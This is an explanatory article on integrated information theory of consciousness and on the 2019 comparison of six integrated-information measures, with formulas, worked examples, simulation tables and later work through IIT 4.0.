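# The 2019 comparison of integrated-information measures by Mediano, Seth and Barrett, and what it means for claims about consciousness

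## How one idea led to six formulas, 1994 to 2016

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that it forms an irreducible whole, which means it generates more information as a whole than its parts generate separately. The theory measures that degree with a number called Φ (phi). Tononi claims that Φ is the amount of consciousness, not merely a sign of it.

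A claim like that depends heavily on the formula for Φ, and there is more than one. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) computed six candidates, all attempts to express the same idea, on the same small simulated networks and found that no two agreed in every case.

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, explain that idea with a photodiode and a camera. A photodiode in front of a screen has two states, light and dark, so it generates 1 bit of information when the screen goes dark. A person watching the same screen generates far more information, because the screen might have shown any frame of any film and the person enters one of an enormous number of states. A digital camera with a million photodiodes also has an enormous number of states (2 to the power of a million), but few people would call it conscious.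 The camera lacks integration because its photodiodes never interact, so it would perform exactly as before if its chip were cut into a million pieces.

### Measuring a whole against its parts

The idea is older than integrated information theory. In *A measure for brain complexity*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) noted that local brain areas differ in what they do (segregation), yet the brain acts as one in perception and behaviour (integration). They wanted a number that is high only when a system has both, a combination that later writers call dynamical complexity.

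Their tool was entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two coins tossed separately have 2 bits between them. Glue the coins together so that they always land alike, and the pair has only 1 bit, although each coin taken alone still has 1. The difference between the summed entropies of the elements and the entropy of the whole, here 1 bit, is the total correlation (TC). In the notation of *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, the 1994 measure for N elements is

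C = Σᵢ [ (i/N) · TC(whole) − average TC of the subsets with i elements ]

The measure is large when small subsets of a system look independent but the whole does not. It is low when all the elements act independently or all move in step. *Consciousness and complexity*, a 2021 review, gives a practical reason for considering both synchrony and entropy. Synchrony alone would give a high score to an unconscious seizure, and entropy alone cannot distinguish one interacting system from a collection of unconnected elements.

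The 1994 measure has no direction of influence in it, and no time. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, added direction. Split a system into A and B, replace the outputs of A with random noise, and see how much of that noise shows up in B. The yardstick is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

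For the glued coins, I is 1 bit, because seeing one coin is enough to know how the other landed. The same formula can be applied to a single system at two moments. The result is the time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the system's state one step earlier from its present state. Most of the formulas below subtract something from that quantity.

Balduzzi and Tononi took time into account in 2008. They treat every possible past state as equally likely and ask which pasts the present state rules out. One of their examples has three AND gates, each of which switches on only if the other two were both on. There are eight possible past states. If the gates are now at 001, the only possible past is 110, so the system has generated log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they are at 000, four pasts remain possible and the system has generated 1 bit.

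Next comes the comparison with the parts. Take four elements that form two separate couples, where the members of a couple copy each other's last state. The whole generates 4 bits and each couple generates 2 by itself, so nothing remains for the whole to add, and Φ is 0. Had one cut the system differently, straight through both couples, the parts would have accounted for none of the 4 bits and the system would have looked highly integrated. To avoid this, Balduzzi and Tononi search for the cut across which the system loses least, the minimum information partition:

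MIP = the partition P that minimises f(P) / K(P)

Here f(P) is the information lost across the cut, and K(P) is a correction for uneven cuts. Cutting off a single element nearly always loses little information because one element holds little, so without a correction Φ would mostly measure the smallest piece. Balduzzi and Tononi set K to the entropy of the smallest part times the number of other parts. They use K only to choose the cut, and Φ is the uncorrected f for that cut. The number of cuts grows at least exponentially with the number of elements, which is one reason nobody has computed Φ for a brain.

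The six measures that Mediano and colleagues compared mostly descend from the 2008 version of Φ. IIT's own measure has since changed, with version 3.0 in 2014 and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* in 2023, and *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* changed the formula again in 2026.

### The fork

The 2008 measure works only for systems with a finite list of states and no memory beyond the last step. Brain recordings meet neither condition. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, trace both limits to the measure's assumption that all past states are equally likely. A voltage can take any value on the number line, and probability cannot be spread evenly over an infinite line. If a system has a longer memory, the assumption could apply to all its earlier states, to only the most recent with the others set to zero, or to one of them with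 the rest filled in from a model. Barrett and Seth saw no obvious way to choose.

To fix this, they dropped the assumption and used the states that the system actually visits. This change led to two formulas in place of one.

Average the 2008 measure over all present states, and the information beyond a given cut is

I(X₀; X₁) − Σₖ I(M₀ᵏ; M₁ᵏ)

where X₀ and X₁ are the past and present of the whole, and M₀ᵏ and M₁ᵏ the past and present of part k. Replace each mutual information with an entropy minus a conditional entropy, and regroup:

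[ Σₖ H(M₀ᵏ | M₁ᵏ) − H(X₀ | X₁) ] − [ Σₖ H(M₀ᵏ) − H(X₀) ]

The second bracket is the total correlation again, this time among the parts at one moment. When all past states are equally likely, the parts are independent, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole and the bracket is zero. The 2008 measure can then be written either as the difference of mutual informations or as the first bracket alone. With the states that a system actually visits, the second bracket is usually above zero, so the two forms give different values and one has to choose between them.

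The difference of mutual informations became whole-minus-sum Φ (Φ_WMS), which Barrett and Seth made their main proposal. The first bracket alone is Φ̃, or stochastic interaction, a quantity that the mathematician Nihat Ay had already introduced for other purposes. For any given cut the relation between them is exact:

Φ̃ = Φ_WMS + I(M¹; …; Mʳ)

The last term is the information that the r parts share at a single moment. Mediano and colleagues describe the two as equally valid analogues of the 2008 measure, and the algebra supports this.

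Φ_WMS and Φ̃ can give different values for the same pair of elements, each of which copies the other. With all four past states equally likely, both measures give 2 bits. If the pair instead starts at 01 and runs undisturbed with the same wiring, it alternates between 01 and 10 forever. The present state of the whole then carries 1 bit of information about its past. Each element taken alone also carries 1 bit about its own past, since its present state is always the opposite of its previous one. Φ_WMS is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 bit, while Φ̃ is 0.

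Barrett and Seth acknowledged the change. They read the 2008 measure as describing a capacity, everything the system could do, and their own as describing a process, what the system does. They side with William James, who thought of consciousness as a process. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), the physicist Max Tegmark objects to treating all past states as equally likely, because typical neurons in a brain like that would fire about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure. Defenders of IIT can reply that the theory concerns what a mechanism would do in any state, including states it never reaches. This disagreement is about what Φ is for, so data on the states a system visits cannot settle it.

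Φ_WMS can be negative, and a negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading it as "net synergy", where a value below zero means that the parts mostly duplicate each other's information. Φ̃ is never negative, but it can exceed the total information that the system's present state carries about its past. For example, if a new coin toss sets two elements to the same value at every step, the present state carries no information about the past, yet Φ̃ is 1 bit. No information flows between the elements, although the same information flows into both, and Tegmark thinks it debatable whether this should count as integration.

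### Four more formulas

Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, criticized the 2008 measure using small example circuits. In one, a two-element system has a Φ of 2.58 bits in one of its states, although its entropy is only 2 bits. In another, replacing an element that is always off with a second AND gate lowers average Φ from 0.5 to 0.189 bits. In a third, a ring of four elements that only pass their states along scores 2 bits, more than networks in which every element depends on all the others.

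Griffith's substitute, integrated synergy (ψ), relies on a scheme called partial information decomposition. The scheme divides what two sources tell about a target into four pieces: what only the first source supplies, what only the second supplies, what both supply (redundancy), and what they supply only when taken together (synergy). The usual example of synergy is an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on: neither input alone tells anything about the output, and the two together determine it. ψ keeps only that last piece:

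ψ = I(X₀; X₁) − max over P of I∪(M₀¹, …, M₀ʳ; X₁)

The term I∪ is the "union" information, all the information about the system's future that can be obtained from the parts without combining them. Shannon's theory supplies only three equations for the four pieces, so calculating them requires a definition of redundancy, and specialists do not agree on one. Griffith therefore used only the properties everyone accepts and computed a lower and an upper bound. The bounds can be far apart. For the couple with equally likely pasts, they allow any value from 0 to 1 bit.

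Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, went back to the fork and laid down two requirements. Integrated information should never be negative, and it should never exceed the information in the whole system. Φ_WMS breaks the first and Φ̃ the second. Their own measure, Φ*, meets both by construction. Imagine a decoder that tries to recover the past state from the present one. With the true probabilities it extracts I(X₀; X₁). Now give it a simplified model in which each part depends only on its own past:

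q(X₁ | X₀) = Πₖ p(M₁ᵏ | M₀ᵏ)

The decoder now extracts a smaller amount of information, I*, and the measure is the loss, Φ* = I − I*. Φ* stays between zero and I because a worse model can't increase the amount extracted or reduce it below zero.

Oizumi and colleagues also proved that Φ* equals the 2008 measure when all past states are equally likely. At least three formulas therefore agree under that assumption and differ without it. They then tried all three on electrical recordings from the brain surface of an awake monkey, comparing the present with moments from 1 to 500 milliseconds earlier. Φ_WMS was negative at short lags, and Φ̃ stayed large even as the information between past and present fell towards zero. Φ* stayed within its bounds and peaked at around 20 milliseconds. This shows that the violations happen in real data, but not that Φ* tracks consciousness, since they analysed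 only waking recordings. Φ* is also harder to understand, because I* involves a search for the best value of an extra parameter and Φ* does not reduce to simple entropies. Mediano and colleagues found that the published formula for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables was wrong and had to derive it again, although the original simulations matched their corrected version.

Three of the same researchers proposed a different repair. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, consider every possible model in which the links between parts are cut, and pick the one closest to the real system. The distance to it is the geometric measure:

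Φ_G = min over q of D(p ‖ q), where q(M₁ᵏ | X₀) = q(M₁ᵏ | M₀ᵏ) for every part k

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Φ̃ is also a minimum distance, but over a narrower set of models, in which the present states of the parts must also be independent of each other given the past. The models for Φ_G can include correlations between the parts at the same moment, so shared noise does not count as integration. Widening the set of models cannot increase the minimum distance, so Φ_G never exceeds Φ̃. By a similar argument, Φ_G never exceeds I. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, later placed four of the proposed measures in one geometric scheme and found a hierarchy among them. Φ_G is the hardest of the six to compute. Mediano and colleagues know of no closed formula for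 it in any system, so the minimum must be found numerically.

The sixth measure, causal density (CD), comes from a separate tradition in econometrics and neuroscience, and is not strictly a Φ at all. It has no minimum information partition and makes no comparison of whole with parts. It averages the transfer entropy (TE), the extra help that one part's present gives in predicting another part's future once everything else is known:

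CD = (1 / r(r−1)) · Σ TE(Mⁱ → Mʲ | the rest), over all ordered pairs of different parts

Mediano and colleagues included causal density because researchers already use it to measure dynamical complexity, and because it is zero for both fully independent and fully synchronised systems. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari reject it because it can exceed the information in the whole system. In their example, two elements both become the XOR of their past states. Each transfer entropy is 1 bit, so they sum to 2 bits, but the whole system carries only 1. This objection applies to the sum of the transfer entropies. Mediano and colleagues instead use the average, which is exactly 1 bit here, and prove that it never exceeds the information in the whole system.

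For systems this small one can work out all six measures by hand, in bits:

| System of two elements | Whole, I(X₀; X₁) | Φ_WMS | Φ̃ | ψ | Φ* | Φ_G | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both become the XOR of their past states; all pasts equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each copies the other; all pasts equally likely | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each copies the other; alternating between 01 and 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
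| One fresh coin toss sets both at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is the easy case, because all the system's information about its past is in the combination of its elements. The measures disagree about copying, where each element takes on the other's previous state, even under the old assumption. ψ need not count copying as integration, because each element taken alone already predicts the other's next state. Φ_G counts one of the two bits, because a model with the links cut can still correlate the two present states in a way that recovers the other bit.

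The original papers also differed in how they cut their systems. Barrett and Seth kept the 2008 search with its correction for lopsided cuts. Griffith searched without the correction, arguing that ψ does not need one. For Φ*, Φ_G and CD, the inventors did no search and split the system into single elements. Two groups reporting "integrated information" could therefore be using different quantities, different cuts, or both.

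### Hundreds of options

Tegmark tried to organize the proposed measures by listing the choices that anyone designing a Φ must make. These are how to approximate the system by two disconnected halves (5 options), which probability distributions to compare (4), what to treat as known about the current state (3), and how to measure the distance between the distributions (7). Together, the options give 420 possible measures. Most are zero, undefined or duplicates of one another, and with the standard choice of distance, Tegmark was left with 21.

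Tegmark then graded the measures. A good measure should never be negative, should stay finite, should be zero when the two halves are truly separate, and should not be zero just because a system is deterministic. Other properties are desirable only to some people, such as being zero when influence runs only one way, which IIT requires. Φ_WMS fails the first test because it can be negative. In Tegmark's example, a pair of matching bits that never change, it is −1. Tegmark lists seven "truly attractive" measures in one part of the paper and six in another, which omits Φ*. Φ_G and ψ fall outside his scheme.

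The shortlist still does not single out one measure because researchers disagree about which properties a measure should have. For systems observed over a long, steady period, one measure on the list is identical to Φ̃, which Oizumi and colleagues had rejected because it can exceed the information in the whole. Tegmark keeps it because he does not require that bound. He leaves open whether a few axioms might single out one measure, as Claude Shannon's did for entropy.

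These arguments relied on definitions, two-element examples and a little data. By the end of 2016, nobody had computed Φ* or Φ_G on a model network with more than two components.

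## The 2019 comparison and its results

Mediano and colleagues tried all six measures on one type of network, simple enough for the formulas to give exact answers. At every step each element takes a new value, which is a weighted sum of the elements' present values plus some random noise:

X(t+1) = A · X(t) + noise

The matrix A lists the strengths of the links. The noise follows a bell curve and is drawn independently at every step, but the noise in different elements can be correlated, with correlation c. The elements receive independent noise when c = 0, and their noise becomes identical as c approaches 1.

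Nobody has to run such a network to measure it. A and c determine the long-run covariance matrix Σ of the elements through the equation

Σ = A Σ Aᵀ + Σ(noise)

and for bell-curve variables the covariances determine every mutual information:

I(X; Y) = ½ log [ det Σ(X) / det Σ(X | Y) ]

All the measures except Φ* and Φ_G follow directly from these.

Mediano and colleagues varied the strength of the links, their arrangement, the share of possible links present, and the noise correlation c. More and stronger links should increase integration, while shared noise makes the elements more alike and so reduces segregation. As controls, they computed the time-delayed mutual information of the whole network and the average correlation between its elements.

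Mediano and colleagues applied the same rule to all six measures so that the choice of cut would not affect the results. They tried every division into two equal halves, of which there are 35 for eight elements, and kept the lowest value. Using equal halves makes the correction for lopsided cuts unnecessary. For ψ, they chose a definition of redundancy under which the "union" information equals the information that the more informative part provides alone, so their results for ψ hold only for that definition.

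### Two elements

The smallest network has two elements, and all four entries of A have the same value, a. Each element therefore depends equally on its own past and on the other's. There is only one way to cut two elements apart, so any difference between the measures comes from their formulas, not from the choice of cut.

According to Mediano and colleagues, a good dynamical measure should fall to zero as c approaches 1. By then the two elements are nearly copies of each other, and a collection of copies contains nothing that one copy lacks. (At exactly c = 1 the Gaussian formulas break down.) The paper plots the results for a = 0.4 as curves. Calculating from its formulas gives these values in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits:

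| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information of the whole | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Φ_WMS | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Φ̃ | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| ψ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Φ* | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Φ_G | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CD | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Only ψ, Φ* and CD head for zero.

This network carries information forward only in the sum of its two elements, because their difference is new noise at every step. Each step keeps 80% of the sum and adds new noise. Raising c increases the variance of the sum and of its added noise in the same proportion, so the total in the top row stays at ½ ln(1/(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.51.

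Φ_WMS goes negative because it subtracts the same information twice. At c = 0, each element has a correlation of 0.59 with its own past, which corresponds to 0.21 nats, so the two elements together account for 0.42 of the 0.51 nats. At c = 0.9, the correlation is 0.79 and each element accounts for 0.48 nats. Subtracting both from 0.51 leaves −0.45. Φ_WMS crosses zero at about c = 0.15 and tends towards −0.51 as c increases.

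Stronger coupling can have the same effect without shared noise. At c = 0, Φ_WMS rises to about 0.09 at a = 0.35, then falls below zero by a = 0.45 because strongly coupled elements also come to resemble each other.

Φ̃ has the opposite problem, because the information the elements share at a single moment grows without limit as they become identical. At c = 0.9, Φ̃ is 0.86, well above the 0.51 the whole system carries. Mediano and colleagues describe Φ̃ as rising steadily with c, but their formula gives a slight dip first, from 0.211 at c = 0 to 0.206 near c = 0.12. The dip doesn't affect the argument.

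Φ_G stays constant as c changes, because c cancels out of it just as it cancels out of the total. Whether that is a fault is debatable. Oizumi and colleagues, who devised Φ_G, say that integrated information should quantify all the causal interactions between the parts. The links in this network are the same at c = 0.9 as at c = 0, so a constant value seems right by that standard. The expectation that Φ_G should fall to zero comes from the older idea of dynamical complexity, which requires the parts to differ as well as interact. Mediano and colleagues add, citing an anonymous reviewer, that Φ_G does fall as noise correlation increases in systems with discrete states.

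### Eight elements

Mediano and colleagues next varied coupling strength and noise correlation in an eight-element network. Barrett and Seth had optimised this network for high Φ_WMS with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. Φ̃ still rose sharply at high c, and Φ* and CD still fell, though less steeply. ψ and Φ_G rose slightly with c, whereas ψ had dropped quickly towards zero with two elements. Φ_WMS showed none of its earlier instability and never went negative.

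They then held c at zero and compared six different wirings. Ranked from highest (1) to lowest (6), the networks come out as follows:

| Network | Φ_G and ψ | Φ_WMS and Φ* | Φ̃ and CD | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Optimised for Φ_WMS, links of varying strength | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimised for Φ_WMS, links of equal strength | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
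| Two-way ring with two long-range shortcuts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The six measures largely agree, producing only three orderings, all with the same two networks at the top and the same one at the bottom. Φ_WMS, which performed poorly with two elements, ranks these networks exactly as Φ* does. Mediano and colleagues call the consistency "initially encouraging" for work on real data. They also report that the rankings by every measure except Φ_WMS hold when they add noise correlation.

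The order is strange, though. A one-way ring, in which each element only passes its state to the next, ranks above almost all the others, and the fully connected network, which has the most links, comes last. Mediano and colleagues attribute its last place to the high correlation between its elements. That can't be the whole explanation, because the optimised network with links of varying strength has the highest average correlation of the six and still ranks first or second.

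Much of the answer probably lies in how Mediano, Seth and Barrett put the networks on a common scale. They multiplied each matrix A by a constant so that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, was 0.9. The spectral radius has to stay below 1, or the activity grows without limit. After scaling, the single incoming link to each element of the one-way ring has a strength of 0.9, while each of the seven incoming links to an element of the fully connected network has a strength of about 0.13.

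By the paper's formulas, the ring then carries 6.64 nats of information about its past, and the fully connected network only 0.89. No measure except Φ̃ can exceed a network's total, so the fully connected network could hardly have scored high on the others. For comparison, the ring's Φ_WMS is 1.66 nats, because the cut that loses the least information severs two links worth 0.83 nats each.

Mediano and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the scale matters. With a spectral radius of 0.5, which Barrett and Seth had used, the two optimised networks have the highest Φ_WMS and the ring no longer ranks first. So even with the formula and the cut fixed, which wiring is the most integrated depends on how strongly the elements drive one another.

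Mediano, Seth and Barrett also compared the rankings with the small-world index, which measures network structure and ignores dynamics. The index is high when neighbours form tight clusters but any element is only a few links from any other. They report a rank correlation of around −0.4 between this index and the rankings by Φ_G, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that structurally more complex networks integrate less information. However, the printed rankings give correlations of −0.2 for Φ_G and ψ and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, neither set of figures is strong evidence, since the correlations between random orderings of six items have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Their later, milder statement that none of the measures strongly reflects structural complexity is easier to defend.

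### Random networks

Six hand-picked networks are a small sample, so Mediano and colleagues also generated random networks in which each possible link is present with a fixed probability, called the density. For each combination of density and noise correlation, they averaged each measure over 50 networks, again with a spectral radius of 0.9.

Φ* now rose with c, after falling in both of the smaller studies. The effect of raising the noise correlation across the three settings was:

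| Measure | Two elements | Optimised eight-element network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_WMS | Falls below zero | Weak effect, never negative | Falls |
| Φ̃ | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| ψ | Falls | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Φ* | Falls | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Φ_G | No change | Rises slightly | Rises |
| CD | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls |

The time-delayed mutual information also rose with c in the random networks, although it had been constant in the other two settings. Φ* is a share of that total, so part of its rise may come from the increase in the total, a possibility that Mediano, Seth and Barrett do not pursue.

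The results were more uniform for density. Every measure except Φ_G peaked at an intermediate density, while Φ_G kept rising as links were added. Mediano and colleagues take the intermediate peak as evidence that the measures respond to integration. They attribute the decline at higher densities to scaling all the networks to the same spectral radius, which makes each link weaker as more are added. The decline might disappear if total coupling grew with the number of links.

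Their last test addresses dynamical complexity more directly. A measure that reflects it should be highest in networks whose elements are moderately correlated, which they treat as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and CD all peak in the middle range. Φ̃ has a modest peak there but mostly rises with correlation, and Φ_WMS mostly falls. The sample covers the range of correlations fairly evenly, so the peaks are not caused by having more networks in the middle range.

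### The verdict and its limits

Mediano and colleagues conclude that ψ, Φ* and CD reflect both segregation and integration and deserve further development. They report that Φ̃ mostly follows the noise correlation, Φ_G mostly follows the coupling, and Φ_WMS is "erratic", which makes it less promising for use on data. The published wording is more careful than the preprint's. In the preprint, they recommended ψ, Φ* and CD as measures of integrated information, but in the journal they described them as measures of dynamical complexity.

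The evidence for the three favourites is uneven. Mediano, Seth and Barrett prefer them partly because they decrease as noise correlation increases, but ψ did not do so in the optimised network and Φ* did not in the random ones. Only causal density, which is not strictly a Φ, decreased in every case. It is also the only one of the three that researchers know how to estimate from continuous data that do not follow a bell curve. For analysing brain recordings, the comparison arguably supports causal density more than any version of Φ.

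The measures differ in their mathematical properties too. In the appendices, Mediano and colleagues show that ψ, with their definition of redundancy, can change when the same process runs backwards. In a two-element example where only the first element receives links, both of strength a, ψ is ½ log(1 + a²) forwards and ½ log(1 + a⁴) backwards. With a = 0.4, these values are 0.074 and 0.013 nats. Φ_WMS, Φ̃ and Φ_G are the same in both directions. Mediano and colleagues state that no two measures have exactly the same properties, but they leave open whether Φ* is symmetric in time. If it is, Φ* and Φ_G match on all six properties they list.

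Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that their test was narrow. All the networks were linear and Gaussian, but real data often are not (the firing of populations of neurons typically follows an exponential distribution), and they call for the same comparison on discrete and non-Gaussian systems. When they searched over all two-part cuts instead of only equal halves, Φ_WMS became even more erratic. The formulas also assume that a system's statistics stay constant over time, which is doubtful for a long recording and hard to check in a short one.

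The time lag is another choice, and the 2019 comparison always related the present state to the state one step earlier. Liardi, Sas and colleagues, including Mediano, examined this choice in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025). They analysed a chain of randomly moving particles joined by springs, where the physical interactions are known exactly. Information measures matched those interactions more reliably when the lag was close to the system's own time scale. Someone analysing a brain recording does not know in advance which lag that is.

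The comparison did not include IIT's own Φ, which starts by treating all states as equally likely, and this is its most important limit for claims about consciousness. In *Be careful what you measure*, a NeuroBanter blog post on the paper, Seth wrote that "we should be very cautious" about applying the results to current versions of IIT. He also defended leaving Φ out, because its newer versions are extremely hard to compute for anything real, and called the emphasis on usable measures "a feature, not a bug". He finds the disagreement between the measures worrying if people use them uncritically.

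Mediano went further in *Integrated information theory in complex neural systems*, a doctoral thesis dated October 2019. Mediano argues that the axioms of IIT are not specific enough to determine a unique measure, and reports that the available measures do not behave as the theory predicts when applied to recordings of brain activity.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett all returned to the comparison in *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026). They and their co-authors cite it as showing that the measures often move in different directions under the same change of parameters. They object to calling any such measure an approximation to Φ, because an approximation needs a known limit on its error. They call the measures "proxies" instead, because the measures share some of the properties that IIT requires of Φ, but nobody can say how far their values are from Φ.

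## Why the measures disagree, and whether IIT's own Φ escapes, 2019 to 2026

The 2019 simulations showed that the measures disagree, but not why. Mediano, Rosas, Seth, Barrett and colleagues worked on an explanation in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). They revised the paper for a journal and added more data in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025).

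### Sixteen kinds of information

Partial information decomposition, the scheme behind Griffith's ψ, separates information about a system's future into redundancy, synergy and what comes from each element alone. It treats the future as a single block, so it does not show which elements end up with the information. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) sorts the future in the same way as the past. With two elements, the past and the future each have four forms of information, which makes sixteen combinations, called atoms. For example, when both elements become the XOR of their past states, synergy turns into redundancy because both elements now hold the result.

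Mediano and colleagues wanted to know which atoms each measure counts, so they built sixteen tiny systems with one bit of one atom in each. They tossed a fair coin and wrote the result into the past states. For redundancy they copied it to both elements, for unique information they gave it to one element and set the other at random, and for synergy they stored it only in whether the two states matched. They wrote the same coin into the future states in one of the same ways. The signs below show how each measure responds, with mirror-image atoms merged into one row:

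| Past form → future form | Φ_WMS | ψ | Φ_G | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy → synergy | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy → one element | + | + | + | + |
| Synergy → redundancy | + | + | + | + |
| One element → synergy | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy → synergy | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One element → same element | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One element → other element | + | 0 | + | + |
| One element → redundancy | 0 | 0 | + | + |
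| Redundancy → one element | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy → redundancy | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four measures agree in only four of the ten rows. ψ counts only what starts as synergy. Causal density misses everything that ends as synergy, because each transfer entropy involves only one target element. Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures differ "not only in practice but also in principle".

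Their clearest example uses three systems that all have a Φ_WMS of 1 bit. In the first system, the second element copies the first. In the second, the first element becomes the XOR of both. In the third, each element looks random, but whether the two match never changes. According to the signs in the table, ψ is zero for the first system, and Φ_G and CD are zero for the third.

But the table only partly explains why the measures disagree. Its columns for Φ_G and CD are identical, although Mediano and colleagues write that each measure captures a distinct combination of atoms. In the two-element simulations, CD fell as the noise correlation rose while Φ_G did not change, and the table's signs alone cannot explain this difference. Φ_G is not a simple sum of atoms, so its size needs a separate explanation. The table omits Φ* and Φ̃. Φ̃ could hardly be a sum of atoms, since it includes information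 that the parts share at a single moment, and the atoms cover only information that passes from past to future.

The decomposition also complicates the case for causal density, which had seemed the most usable measure for brain recordings in the 2019 comparison. Of the four kinds of atom in a transfer entropy, only one is plain transfer from one element to the other. Mediano and colleagues analysed heartbeat and breathing in 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath, as earlier work had found. But the difference came mostly from synergy that ended up in one element, and plain transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions.

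### Repairing whole-minus-sum Φ

Φ_WMS becomes negative because of information that both elements hold before and after (last row of the table), which the formula adds once and subtracts twice. This is why the pair that alternates between 01 and 10 scores −1 bit.

The revised measure, Φ^R, adds the redundancy back. With the simplest definition of redundancy, the smallest amount of information that any one part's past carries about any one part's present, it is

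Φ^R = I(X₀; X₁) − Σₖ I(M₀ᵏ; M₁ᵏ) + min over i, j of I(M₀ⁱ; M₁ʲ)

In the two-element network with a = 0.4 and c = 0.9, Φ^R is 0.51 − 2 × 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.03 nats, compared with −0.45 for Φ_WMS. At c = 0, Φ^R is 0.30 nats. Like ψ, Φ* and CD, it therefore approaches zero as the elements become copies of each other.

Replacing Φ_WMS with the revised measure, Φ^R, can reverse a conclusion. Mediano and colleagues simulated activity across a whole human brain, using a map of real anatomical connections, and varied the overall coupling between regions. They averaged both measures over all pairs of regions. Near the coupling at which the model best fits recordings from awake people, Φ_WMS dropped sharply below zero and Φ^R peaked. Someone using only Φ_WMS would have concluded that the model is least integrated when it best matches a waking brain.

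But Φ^R, like ψ, depends on how one defines redundancy, a choice that Φ_WMS did not require. *Decomposing past and future* proposes another definition, for systems with discrete states. The signs in the table hold for any definition that meets a few mild conditions, but the sizes of the atoms depend on the definition. The choice may matter little in practice. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulations, Mediano and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between Φ^R values under two definitions.

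### The reply that none of these is Φ

A defender of IIT can accept all this and answer that it concerns the wrong quantities. A measure computed from recordings depends on which states the system happened to visit during the recording. On IIT's account, an experience exists for the system itself, so its amount cannot depend on an observer's data. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* therefore uses interventions that set the system to each possible state, finds the probability of each next state, and weights all the starting states equally. Φ_WMS and Φ̃ differ only because Barrett and Seth gave up equal weights, so a theory that keeps them does not have to choose between the two measures.

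Equal weights do not settle everything, since Φ_G and CD differ from Φ_WMS even then. IIT 4.0 goes further and derives its measure from the theory's starting points. IIT begins with axioms, properties that every experience supposedly has, such as being specific and being unitary. It turns each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on the physical system. For a present state s and a possible next state s′, the measure is

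ii(s, s′) = p(s′ | s) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′) is the chance of s′ averaged over all present states. The logarithm records how far the present state raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front shrinks the result when the probability is spread over many outcomes. Of all the possible next states, the one with the highest value counts as the system's effect.

A single on/off unit whose next state is certain, where chance would give ½, has a value of 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. Adding a second unit whose next state is set by a fresh coin toss lowers the value to ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, because any particular joint outcome then has probability ½, against ¼ by chance. Ordinary information would stay at 1 bit. Each further random unit halves the value again.

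This formula comes from a quantity called the intrinsic difference. The claim to uniqueness rests on a theorem that only this quantity has three properties: it is zero exactly when the system makes no difference, it grows when the system gains noiseless units but shrinks when it gains noisy ones, and it refers to one specific state instead of an average. To measure integration, IIT 4.0 replaces the links across a cut with noise and computes how much the probability of the selected state falls. It sets negative results to zero, so the measure cannot go negative as Φ_WMS can. The smaller of the cause and effect values at the weakest cut is φ, which determines which set of units is conscious. The amount of consciousness, Φ, is a sum of similar values for the subsets within that set and for the overlaps between their causes and effects.

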